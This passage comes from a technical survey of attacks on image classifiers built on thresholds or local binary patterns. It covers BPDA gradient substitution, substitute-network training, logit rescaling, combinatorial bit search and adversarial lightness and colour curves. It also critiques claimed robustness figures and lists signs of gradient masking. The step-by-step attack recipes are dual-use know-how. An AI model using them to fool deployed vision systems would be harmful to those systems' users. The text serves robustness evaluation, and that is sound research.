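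## What happened when attacks were adapted to the thresholds?

An attacker who knows how an encoding works can avoid relying on the slope of its thresholds by replacing them with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this method, called backward-pass substitution (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They tried it and related attacks on nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine depended on missing or misleading gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

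### Backward-pass substitution on an LBP layer

The simplest version suits defences whose output $g(x)$ stays close to the image $x$, such as those that clean or round it. The attacker runs the network on $g(x)$, computes the gradient of the loss there and applies it to $x$, as if $g$ had changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues used this method to bypass a defence that rounds pixels to fewer grey levels.

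An LBP map looks nothing like the image it came from, so this shortcut isn't available. The attacker needs a smooth function that resembles the comparison, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(\tau d)$ with its adjustable steepness τ. One step of PGD against a network with a plain 3×3 LBP layer then goes as follows:

1. Compute the hard bits $b_{c,p} = s(x_p - x_c)$ of the current image, for every centre $c$ and neighbour $p$.
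2. Run the rest of the network on these bits and compute the loss $L$.
3. Backpropagate in the usual way as far as the bits, which gives $\partial L / \partial b_{c,p}$ for each of them.
4. Multiply each of these values by the sigmoid's slope at that comparison, $\sigma'_\tau(d)$. Add the result to the neighbour's gradient and subtract it from the centre's.
5. Take the usual PGD step, which moves every pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign.

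Two adjacent pixels $i$ and $j$ share two bits, one in each pixel's code, and the sigmoid has the same slope at $d$ and $-d$. Away from the border, the gradient for pixel $i$ therefore simplifies to

$$G_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \sigma'_\tau(x_i - x_j)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_{j,i}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_{i,j}}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ contains its eight neighbours. This formula applies the general recipe to the LBP and isn't a published attack on an LBP network. The bracket estimates how much the loss would gain if pixel $i$ became brighter than pixel $j$. The slope decides how much weight that comparison gets, and it can easily give weight to the wrong ones.

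Suppose pixel $i$ has the value 120, the budget is 8 and only three neighbours matter. The last three columns show what each neighbour contributes to $G_i$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Neighbour | Bracket | Can the bits flip? | τ = 10 | τ = 50 | τ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | +1 | yes | +2.48 | +10.76 | +0.00015 |
| 119 | −0.1 | yes | −0.25 | −1.24 | −1.90 |
| 60 | −4 | no | −3.17 | −0.002 | 0 |
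| Total | | | −0.94 | +9.52 | −1.90 |
| The attack makes the pixel | | | darker | brighter | darker |

Brightening the pixel is the right move, because the comparison with 124 matters most among those the attacker can change. With τ = 10, the sigmoid is so flat that the neighbour at 60 pushes the attack towards darkening the pixel, although the attacker could never make the pixel darker than that neighbour. With τ = 1000, the sigmoid is so steep that only near-ties count. A comparison one level from a tie gets over 100,000 times the weight of one four levels away, so a bit that hardly matters determines whether the attack brightens or darkens the pixel.

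With a budget of 8, the attacker can flip comparisons between values that differ by up to about 16 levels. At τ = 50, the slope is 16% of its maximum for a difference of 16 levels and 0.02% for a difference of 50. τ = 50 is therefore a sensible first choice, but the best value will depend on the network, so an attacker should try several. With Ding, Zhao and colleagues' edge branch, using the wrong slope raised measured accuracy by up to 30 points. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried on it.

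An attack should also use the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass as well, their attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. Such an attack searches for images that fool the smooth network, and the real network may treat those images differently.

### Thermometer encoding, claimed and re-tested

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding as a defence against adversarial examples in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018). They started from a common explanation of why these examples work, which is that networks respond almost linearly to their input, so many tiny changes add up. If a linear unit has 3,072 inputs and weights with an average size of 0.01, moving every input by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95.

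The encoding was meant to break this linearity. With ten levels, each pixel becomes ten bits with their own weights, so the first layer's response to brightness can be any step function over those levels instead of a straight line.

But a staircase isn't automatically safer. If each of a pixel's ten weights is a tenth of the old weight, the staircase follows the old line. If pixel values are also evenly spread, the attacker can push about 31% of them across a threshold in the desired direction. Each crossing has the same effect as changing the pixel by 0.1 under the old weight, instead of 0.031. The total change is 3,072 × 0.31 × 0.001, again about 0.95. The network gains something only if it learns a staircase that is better than the line.

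Since ordinary gradients don't pass through the code, Buckman and colleagues designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches among the codes. They also used seven-step LS-PGA for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 8 of 256 grey levels, they reported robust accuracies of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. The second figure would exceed the current RobustBench record of 73.71%.

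They reported 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended network, but 67% on adversarial images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network. An attacker with full access could also use those images, so a good full-access attack should have left accuracy at 67% or lower. LS-PGA was therefore missing many adversarial images.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the $k$-th of $l$ bits on the backward pass by the ramp

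$$\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

The ramp is zero up to the threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. Rounding any positive value up to 1 recovers the exact bit, though the paper's formula mistakenly rounds down. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage at ε = 0.031.

| Network | Under LS-PGA | Under transferred images | Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50 | – | 0 |
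| Encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 67 | 30 |
| Adversarial training alone | – | – | 47 |

The results table gives 47% accuracy for adversarial training alone, but a graph caption gives 50%. Even at half the budget, the encoding alone kept only 1% accuracy, which was not measurably better than a network without it.

Masking therefore accounted for all of the 50% for the encoding alone and at least 50 of the 80 points with adversarial training. The robustness that remained was lower than with adversarial training and no encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on images from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one. So the result doesn't prove that thresholds themselves interfere with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' networks, trained on rounded images, were about as robust as those without rounding.

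The ramp is a crude stand-in compared with the one in the LBP example. With ten levels, an attacker can change only the sixth bit of a pixel at 0.62, but the ramp gives the first six bits equal slopes and the other four none. It still reduced the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to zero. A better stand-in might reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy below 30%. Pixel to Binary Embedding's 54.7% may also be too high because it was measured only against LS-PGA, even if Kishida and Nakayama used a better step size.

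### Training a smooth copy of the network

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the same adversarially trained thermometer network without replacing anything inside it. Their attacker sees only the logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy the images several times and add random noise, from weak to strong.
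2. Record the target network's logits for all the noisy copies.
3. Train a smooth substitute network to predict these logits.
4. Attack the substitute using its gradient, and check each attempt on the target.

The noise probably helps because it averages the hard thresholds into a smooth function that the substitute can learn. Hashemi and colleagues measured the benefit on an ordinary MNIST network by the L2 size of the successful perturbations, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 3.10 without noise in the training data and 1.57 with it. A direct attack with full access needed 1.25.

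With four substitutes, the attack succeeded on all 100 CIFAR-10 images tested, each of which the thermometer network had originally classified correctly. The perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.79. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a size of only 1.74, so the average perturbation was well outside the usual budget, and the 100% success rate is not comparable with the 30% robust accuracy from BPDA. But the result confirms that an attacker can use the network's outputs to find adversarial images fairly close to the originals.

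Hashemi and colleagues also tried an older substitute attack, which uses FGSM and has access only to the predicted class. At the usual budget of 8/255, it fooled the thermometer network on 1% of the images, so a test with this attack alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust. With nearly the same budget, BPDA had fooled the network on about two-thirds of the images it normally gets right. Even at 64/255, when the images were hard for people to recognise, the older attack succeeded on only 69%.

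### Choosing the thresholds for each image

Chen and colleagues found that rounding to a fixed list of colours did little to improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) argue in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* that the fixed list is the problem, because different images need different colours. Their defence, Essential Features, chooses a new list for every image.

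For images with only two grey values, a threshold set halfway between the darkest and brightest pixels has a proven advantage over a fixed one. Suppose the values are 100 and 140, so the threshold is 120. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does the minimum or maximum, so the threshold moves by at most ε. Each pixel starts 20 levels from the threshold, and both can move, so no pixel crosses it as long as ε is below 10. In general, the defence tolerates any change smaller than a quarter of the distance between the two values. With a fixed threshold at 100, a change of one level could be enough to make a pixel cross. Unlike a fixed threshold, the adaptive one also adjusts to linear changes in brightness and contrast.

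Photographs have more than two colours, so the full defence has more steps. It first blurs the image, strongly in flat areas and weakly at edges. It then groups similar colours and drops any that are closer than 3ε to one it has already accepted. Finally, it replaces each pixel with the nearest remaining colour. The defence chooses these colours from the attacked image, so the attacker has some influence over which ones remain.

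Feng and colleagues combined this with a fast form of adversarial training. They attacked the combined defence using PGD with BPDA, treating the colour step as the identity and differentiating the blur with its strength held fixed. They also ran Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, on 500 images for 1,000 iterations. The table compares adversarial training alone with the full defence, in per cent. RESISC45 is a set of aerial photographs, and Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The attack budget was about 8/255 for the first two datasets and 4/255 for Imagenette.

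| Images | Clean accuracy without / with the defence | Under PGD without / with | Under Square Attack without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.43 / 84.52 | 51.72 / 51.97 | 62.6 / 56.2 |
| RESISC45 | 82.00 / 88.24 | 43.89 / 53.33 | 63.8 / 50.6 |
| Imagenette | 93.58 / 95.34 | 75.97 / 80.71 | 89.2 / 91.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the defense gives almost no gain under PGD, and the defended network does worse under Square Attack. On RESISC45, the defended network gains more than 9 points under PGD but loses 13 under Square Attack. With 500 images per network, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

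Under the most damaging attack on each, the defended RESISC45 network is still more accurate than the undefended one, at 50.6% against 43.89%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the bound for the defended network is probably looser. PGD leaves the undefended network with 20 points less accuracy than Square Attack does, as expected of an attack that uses the gradient, but it leaves the defended network with nearly 3 points more. Feng and colleagues attribute this 3-point difference to sampling noise and consider their adapted attack reasonable. They may be right about the noise, but PGD has also lost its 20-point lead. This suggests that the stand-in gradient is poor, so a better attack might remove the defence's gain.

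The Imagenette result is more credible. The defence helps against both attacks, and PGD is stronger than Square Attack by a similar margin on both networks. But the gain is less than 5 points, and PGD ran for only ten steps.

Feng and colleagues report larger gains against attacks that limit the L2 size of the perturbation than against those that limit the change to each pixel. Under PGD, robust accuracy rose from 20.15% to 38.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.09% to 52.44% on RESISC45. Under Square Attack, it rose by 14 points on RESISC45 but only 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Without it, the full defence was 2.46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the usual limit on each pixel.

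Square Attack also casts doubt on an older result. Feng and colleagues trained an ordinary network on black-and-white MNIST digits. Its accuracy was 79.79% under the adapted attack designed by Chen and colleagues, but only 1.6% under Square Attack. A network that they trained on the original digits and only later placed behind the threshold scored 77.37% under the adapted attack and 78.0% under Square Attack. If the 1.6% is right, an attack that replaces the threshold with a smooth approximation can still miss most of the adversarial images. Chen and colleagues' 46.44% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 also came from standard training on images rounded to two levels, so it may be too high.

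### Thresholds inside the network

Among well-studied models, binarized neural networks are the most similar to networks with LBP layers. Their weights and activations are −1 or +1, so each unit outputs the sign of a sum, and training usually relies on a straight-through estimator. Each unit adds up many values, whereas an LBP layer compares pairs of pixels, and the first layer of a binarized network often uses non-binary values. Binarized networks therefore aren't invariant to contrast, but their hard thresholds cause the same problem for gradient attacks.

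On MNIST, *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) compared an ordinary network, a binary one, and a binary one with a small learned factor that shrinks the values in its hidden layers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest version of each at ε = 0.3. The transfer attack applied FGSM to a small smooth network trained to imitate the target.

| Network | FGSM with full access | Transferred FGSM images |
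|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with scaling | 16 | 54 |

FGSM with full access must have missed many of the binary network's adversarial images, because transferred images lower the network's accuracy to 39%. The binary network looks far more robust than the ordinary one under FGSM with full access, but the scaled version, which is just as binary, has no advantage under FGSM.

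Galloway and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the logits, which were about four times larger in a plain binary network. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's logit is larger by 5, this factor is 0.0067. If it is larger by 20, the factor is 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, which leaves no gradient. This happens after the last layer, so a better stand-in for the thresholds wouldn't help.

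Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found similar masking on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD at ε = 8/255 with 20 random starting points and measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Binary weights | 17.91 | 38.49 |
| Binary weights and activations | 1.94 | 59.26 |

With a single starting point, the last figure was 78.01%, so repeating the attack lowered it by almost 19 points. Taking more PGD steps did not help, and images transferred from an ordinary network did more damage than PGD. The networks in the middle row, which have binary weights but no binary activations, also seemed robust, so hard thresholds can't be the only cause.

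Their remedy is to multiply all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers. With β = 0.1, a lead of 20 becomes a lead of 2, and $1 - p$ rises to 0.12. The gradient becomes

$$\beta\,\big(p(\beta) - y\big)\,J,$$

where $p(\beta)$ is the vector of rescaled probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. If β is too large, the term in brackets vanishes. If β is too small, β itself makes the gradient vanish. One of their two methods for choosing β brings the average singular value of $\beta J$, a measure of how strongly it stretches a signal, to 1, and then makes sure that $1 - p$ isn't too small. The other chooses the β at which the gradient reacts most to small changes in the image.

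Gupta and Ajanthan report near-perfect success against binary networks with these attacks. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from gradient masking, which rescaling the output was enough to remove. Someone attacking an LBP network may have to both choose a suitable slope for the comparisons and check that the softmax hasn't already destroyed the gradient.

### Searching the bits directly

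Rescaling doesn't explain all of Galloway and colleagues' results. After 1,000 steps of C&W, their plain binary networks still classified 19% of the MNIST images correctly, while the accuracy of the ordinary networks had fallen to zero much earlier. C&W uses the logits directly, so a saturated softmax can't protect a network from it. Galloway and colleagues suspect a second kind of masking, caused by gradients that change abruptly from one point to the next.

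A network with randomly drawn binary weights in one layer did better still, with 38% after 1,000 attack steps. But the network was different at each step. Athalye and colleagues defeated another randomised defence by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at every step, and that would be the obvious response here.

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid gradients altogether. They describe the whole network by linear inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for every hidden unit. If $a$ is a unit's weighted sum, $h$ its bit, and $L$ and $U$ the lowest and highest values the sum can take, then

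$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1 - h).$$

A positive sum forces $h$ to be 1, because $h = 0$ would require $a \le 0$, and a negative sum likewise forces $h$ to be 0. A general-purpose solver can then find the best perturbation within the budget, with a guarantee that no better one exists. But the computing time grows very quickly. At ε = 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image for a network with two layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200.

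Their faster method, IProp, works backwards through the layers:

1. Work out which bits in the last hidden layer would favour the wrong class, and choose a few that don't yet have the desired value.
2. Find bits in the layer before that would produce as many of the desired bits as possible.
3. Repeat this down to the first hidden layer, then look for a perturbation of the pixels that produces the bits found there.
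4. Run the real network on the result, and keep the perturbation if it improves the attack.

On small fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IProp changed more predictions than repeated FGSM in nearly every setting. FGSM made little progress after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept improving. Khalil and colleagues also varied one input to a small binary network and to its smooth approximation, and the two outputs changed quite differently. So gradient attacks can miss adversarial images even when they use a smooth approximation of the threshold, at least in networks with several layers of thresholds.

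IProp could probably work on LBP networks too. The shortest-path method described earlier solves IProp's third step exactly when every bit in the first layer has to match. The attacker would still have to choose codes that fool the rest of the network and, if no perturbation produced all of them, decide which bits to give up.

### Robustness that remained after the better attacks

Adversarial training works in binary networks, though small ones benefit less. Galloway and colleagues trained ordinary and scaled binary networks on PGD images, then attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The largest versions reached 85% and 85.6% accuracy, respectively. With a quarter as many filters, the ordinary network reached 80.2% and the binary one 67%. FGSM is a one-step attack, so these results don't establish how the networks would perform against the later attacks.

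*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with seven kinds of binary network on CIFAR-10, all without adversarial training. The table shows some of the results at ε = 0.03, as percentages of each network's clean accuracy.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Ordinary network | Range of the seven binary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | everything | 7.87 | 0.00–4.64 |
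| Square Attack | class scores | 18.20 | 17.48–28.44 |
| Boundary | predicted class | 63.67 | 68.09–74.84 |
| Evolutionary | predicted class | 37.79 | 78.51–81.66 |

The Boundary and Evolutionary attacks start with a large perturbation that already changes the predicted class and gradually reduce it. Zhao and colleagues conclude from results like these that binary networks are more robust when the attacker has no access to the gradient. But PGD had already reduced every binary network to less than 5% of its clean accuracy with the same budget. The figures near 80% therefore measure how hard it is to find adversarial images from the predicted class alone. That difficulty may slow an attacker who has no other information, but the robust accuracy of these networks is close to zero.

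Even the PGD figures are probably too high, since an ordinary network without adversarial training should fall to zero accuracy, as it did in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order on ImageNet, where the binary networks scored higher than the ordinary one under attacks with full access to the network. Rescaling the logits would be a natural check on whether that lead is real.

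They also transferred adversarial images between the CIFAR-10 networks. Images computed on binary networks often fooled other binary networks and the ordinary one, but images computed on the ordinary network had little effect on the binary ones. Gupta and Ajanthan had more success transferring images from ordinary networks to binary ones, so the outcome depends on the networks and the attack. A sensible transfer test of an LBP network would use both an ordinary source network and one with thresholds.

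## Against which disturbances does the invariance help?

The attacks described so far could brighten one pixel and darken the next, and monotone invariance does not protect against that. Other disturbances are more limited. A dimmer lamp or a tone curve in photo software changes every pixel by the same rule. Noise changes each pixel separately but is not chosen to cause a wrong answer. Some attackers also apply one rule to every pixel so that the altered image still looks like an ordinary photograph.

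### Lighting and tone

An exact comparison code does not change under any monotone transformation, so neither does the output of a network that receives only the code. *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) lists four things that vary with lighting in real scenes: the geometry of the scene, which produces shadows and shading; the intensity of the light; its colour; and reflections on shiny surfaces. Only a change of intensity comes close to a monotone transformation, though the camera can still create ties by clipping bright areas and rounding dark ones.

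A shadow that halves the light preserves the order of the pixels inside it but can reverse comparisons across its edge. If it covers a pixel at 110 but not its neighbor at 100, the values become 55 and 100. The LBP compares nearby pixels, so the shadow affects only comparisons near its edge. Gradual shading also does little harm because the comparisons are local. If the light falls by 1% from one pixel to the next, only neighbors that differ by about 1% or less can change order.

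A change in the colour of the light multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors. The order within each channel survives, but a grey value mixes the three channels, and its order may not. Here the light turns redder, so red values rise by half and blue values fall by half:

| | Red, green, blue before | Grey (mean) before | Red, green, blue after | Grey (mean) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
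| Pixel A | 120, 60, 60 | 80 | 180, 60, 30 | 90 |
| Pixel B | 60, 90, 120 | 90 | 90, 90, 60 | 80 |

Pixel A is darker than pixel B before the change and brighter afterwards.

In *Evaluation of LBP and Deep Texture Descriptors with a New Robustness Benchmark*, Liu, Fieguth and colleagues (2016) tested how a change of lamp affects texture classification. Their benchmark, RoTeB, includes Outex, a collection of texture photographs taken under several lamps. In a test with 294 textures, they trained each method on images from one lamp and tested it on images from the same lamp or from two others. The multi-scale LBP's accuracy fell from 94.83% with the same lamp to 71.72% with the others. Features from a deep VGG network, which has no built-in invariance to contrast, fell from 93.7% to 71.6%. The LBP's invariance therefore gave it no visible advantage. The version they tested also interpolates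 between pixels, so its invariance is exact only for linear changes.

Alimoussa and El Kaid ran a similar test with 68 Outex textures, and another in which they added noise to the test images. The table shows nearest-neighbour accuracy in per cent. MRELBP is an LBP variant that compares medians of small patches instead of single pixels, and the ResNet-50 features come from training on ImageNet.

| Method | Changed lamp | Added noise |
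|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-scale LBP | 63.93 | 13.24 |
| MRELBP | 87.57 | 90.15 |
| ResNet-50 features | 72.61 | 92.57 |
| FLEX-LBP, learned radii, angles and thresholds | 33.83 | 83.10 |
| FLEX-LBP, fixed settings | 33.49 | 74.12 |
| – with gray-world normalization | 96.99 | 55.15 |
| – with luminance only | 93.38 | 66.03 |
| – with median sampling | 33.12 | 96.10 |
| – with gray-world and median sampling | 96.07 | 92.35 |

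FLEX-LBP did badly under the changed lamp because it also compares pixels across colour channels. Alimoussa and El Kaid matched each test image with its counterpart under the training lamp and found that the new lamp scaled the three channels by different factors. With fixed settings, comparisons within channels reached 79.12% on their own, while comparisons between channels reached only 21.36%.

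Gray-world normalization divides each channel by its mean over the image, which cancels such factors. It raised accuracy to 96.99%, but it can remove useful colour. On stained tissue images, where the colour of the stain helps identify the tissue, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Using luminance alone lowered accuracy by an average of 12.2 points on six texture benchmarks without these disturbances. Alimoussa and El Kaid chose the remedies after diagnosing the failures on these two test sets, so the high figures are probably somewhat inflated.

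Learning the settings weakened the invariance. On the bits from within-channel comparisons, accuracy under the new lamp was 77.79% with fixed settings and 40.66% with learned ones. Alimoussa and El Kaid attribute this to the learned thresholds, which don't scale with the light. All the training images were taken under one lamp, so nothing in training favored preserving the invariance.

Lengyel and colleagues give better evidence that a built-in invariance can help a neural network. Their network's first layer divides local changes in brightness by the local brightness, so doubling the light has no effect. They trained on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object and tested on night-time ones. The layer raised accuracy from 48.31% to 59.67% at night and from 80.39% to 81.49% by day. Versions that also ignored shading, and in some cases the colour of the light or reflections, gained less,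 reaching 50.52% to 53.44% at night. However, the layer keeps the relative sizes of brightness changes, so this isn't a test of comparison codes.

### Random noise

The noise in Alimoussa and El Kaid's test is hardly visible, with a standard deviation of 5.1 grey levels. But neighbouring pixels in the clean images differ by only 4.3 levels on average. Both pixels in a comparison are noisy, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 5.1$, or about 7.2 levels. If the noise is normally distributed, a difference of 4.3 levels changes sign about 28% of the time. These sign changes are what Alimoussa and El Kaid mean when they write that noise drowns single-pixel comparisons.

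Under noise, FLEX-LBP with fixed settings kept 74.12% accuracy, while the ordinary LBP fell to 13.24%. Its comparisons between channels helped because two channels often differ by more than the noise. Used alone, they reached 75.29%, compared with 54.56% for comparisons within channels. Pooling the irregular codes, whose bits change more than twice around the circle, into a single histogram bin added another 17 points. Gray-world normalization lowered accuracy to 55.15%, probably because it shrinks the differences between channels that the noise had left intact.

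Median sampling replaces the centre and each neighbour by the median of a 3×3 patch. In a flat area, this reduces the noise from 5.1 to about 2.1 levels, and accuracy rose to 96.10%. Alimoussa and El Kaid also applied median sampling to the learned version, which reached 97.43%. The median also removes fine detail, which lowered accuracy by 7 points on photographs of wood flooring.

These gains don't hold against an attacker. Random errors in nine pixels partly cancel, but an attacker can move all nine in the same direction and shift their median by the full budget. With ε = 8, the attacker can still change the difference between the medians of two separate patches by 16 levels, the same as for two single pixels. That is enough to reverse the sign of a 15-level difference every time, whereas the noise in this test would reverse it only about 2% of the time.

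RoTeB had shown the same weakness ten years earlier. Liu and colleagues trained on clean images of 24 textures and tested on damaged ones. In per cent, where guessing would give 4.2:

| Damage to the test images | LBP | MRELBP | VGG features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 5 | 17.7 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 1 | 24.6 | 93.8 | 96.5 |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 31.7 | 100.0 | 21.0 |
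| 20% of pixels given random values | 4.2 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

A few bad pixels do so much damage to the LBP because each is used in nine codes. If 5% of the pixels are wrong, about 37% of all 3×3 patches contain at least one wrong pixel. A median of nine values tolerates up to four extreme ones, which explains MRELBP's perfect scores. The local ternary pattern's dead zone made little difference. Under Gaussian noise in RoTeB, the local ternary pattern scored 13.7%, below the LBP. In Alimoussa and El Kaid's test, it scored 16.03%, slightly above the LBP.

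Face recognition gives similar results. *Noise Sensitivity of Local Descriptors vs ConvNets* (Ayami, Shabat and Heukelman, 2018) compared LBP histograms with features from a pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs of ten people, using four classifiers for each. Without noise, the better of two LBP versions averaged 91.8% and the ResNet-50 averaged 89.3%. At the lowest noise level, LBP fell to 68.8% and the ResNet-50 to 76.8%. At the next level, they fell to 51.6% and 65.8%.

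The 76.8% is the average of the four printed results, used here because the printed mean of 56.3% doesn't match them. At the two highest noise levels, the ResNet-50 results are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, so those comparisons are best left aside. The test set was also small, probably 128 images, since nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 1/128.

### Attackers who change only lightness or colour

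A monotone tone curve can be an attack in itself. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, introduced the Adversarial Lightness Attack, which converts an image to the Lab colour space. There the L channel holds lightness, and the a and b channels hold colour. The attack leaves a and b alone and applies one curve to the lightness of every pixel. The curve consists of $T$ straight pieces, usually 64, with one parameter $\theta_t$ each. For a lightness $x$ between $(t-1)/T$ and $t/T$, the new lightness is

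$$F(x) = \frac{T}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \theta_i}\left(\theta_t\Big(x - \frac{t-1}{T}\Big) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i<t}\theta_i\right).$$

The slope of piece $t$ is $T\theta_t$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. The attack follows the gradient of the network's loss with respect to these parameters, not the pixels. The attack has no budget ε, so it can change a pixel's lightness a great deal.

In the first version of the attack, every $\theta_t$ must be positive, so the curve rises everywhere and preserves the order of lightness values. Huang and colleagues found this condition too restrictive and dropped it. With $T = 4$ and parameters 2, −1, 1 and 2, the second piece of the curve slopes downwards and swaps the lightness values 0.30 and 0.45. In the final version, the parameters start at random values between −0.2 and 0.8, so about a fifth of the pieces initially slope downwards.

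These are the success rates against an ordinary ResNet-50, measured on a set of 3,000 ImageNet images:

| Version of the attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Rising curve only | 84.33 |
| Falling pieces allowed | 94.24 |
| Falling pieces and random start | 99.04 |
| Final version, with limits to keep the image natural | 97.53 |

The first row shows that ordinary networks are vulnerable to monotone changes. A network that received only exact comparison codes of the L channel would not have this weakness, and the 84.33% success rate would fall to zero apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. But when the attacker abandons monotone curves, in the second row, the success rate is ten points higher, and a standard measure of visible difference from the original rises only from 0.072 to 0.080. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept unusual patterns of light and shade because an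 extra lamp can produce them in a real scene.

Even a rising curve can change the encoding once its output is rounded. Where the slope is 0.05, about twenty grey levels become one, and the resulting ties turn every 0 in comparisons among those levels into a 1. An attacker could flatten the curve on purpose to cause this, but large areas of equal lightness may look suspicious, so the final version of the attack discourages slopes near zero.

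The guarantee also depends on which channel the code is computed on. For example, a reddish pixel with L = 50, a = 40 and b = 0 and a neutral grey pixel with L = 60 have red values of about 180 and 145 in the standard conversion to RGB. A rising curve that lowers L = 50 to 30 and leaves 60 unchanged preserves the order of lightness, but the red values become about 125 and 145. Their order reverses, so a code computed on the red channel would change.

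Colour attacks raise the same question for each channel. In photo editing, a colour curve is normally a monotone function that acts on each channel separately, and *Exposure* (2017), a framework for automatic retouching, defines it this way. In *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson turned such a filter into an attack called ACE. According to *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), ACE's curve has $K$ straight pieces, and a penalty pulls each parameter towards $1/K$, the value that leaves the image unchanged. The penalty discourages falling pieces but doesn't by itself forbid them.

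AdvColor, from *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), is a simpler attack. It multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by its own factor between 0 and 1, and searches for factors that make a system accept a printed portrait as a live face. The attacker then reproduces the colours with real lamps. If no factor is zero, the digital filter preserves the order of values within each channel, but it can reverse the order of grey values, as the redder light did above.

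ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies one function to all the colours in an image and limits how far each colour value may move. A pixel's new red value can depend on its old green and blue values, so two pixels can change order within a channel. Only pixels with identical colours are certain to stay equal. According to *Back in Black* (2021), ColorFool changes the a and b channels region by region and leaves lightness unchanged.

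| Attack | What it applies | Monotone? | Exact code it cannot change, apart from rounding and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness attack, first version | one curve on L for the whole image | yes | code on L |
| Lightness attack, final version | one curve on L for the whole image | no | none |
| ACE | piecewise-linear colour curve | only if every parameter is positive | code within a channel, if each channel has its own rising curve |
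| AdvColor, digital filter | one factor per RGB channel | yes, if no factor is zero | code within a channel |
| ReColorAdv | one function of all three colour values | not necessarily | none |
| ColorFool | different changes to a and b in each region | L unchanged | code on L |

The protection against ColorFool comes from using only lightness, not from the comparisons. Any network that receives only lightness would be equally safe from it, with or without a threshold, and would lose the same colour information.

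Real lighting weakens the guarantees further. Huang and colleagues photographed 50 objects, computed an attack on each photograph, and rearranged the lighting by hand to imitate the result. The new photographs fooled the network for 80% of the objects. In their example of a cup in front of a bookshelf, the main visible change was darker shadows, which do not affect every pixel in the same way.

The four ImageNet networks that Huang and colleagues attacked were all ordinary convolutional networks. A brief search found no test of any lightness or colour-curve attack on a network with comparison codes. The protection against rising curves follows from the formulas, but nobody appears to have measured it.

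## How can a test tell resistance from masked gradients?

A failed attack looks the same whether the network is resistant or its gradients are masked. An experimenter can tell these cases apart only by running several attacks and comparing the results. Some combinations of results are impossible if every attack works properly, so if one of them appears, at least one attack is faulty.

### Five warning signs

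Athalye and colleagues list five such signs:

1. **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** With full access to the network, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM because it can keep improving after the first step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **A transfer or query attack beats an attack with full access.** An attacker with full access could also run the other attack.
3. **An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails.** Such an attacker may replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
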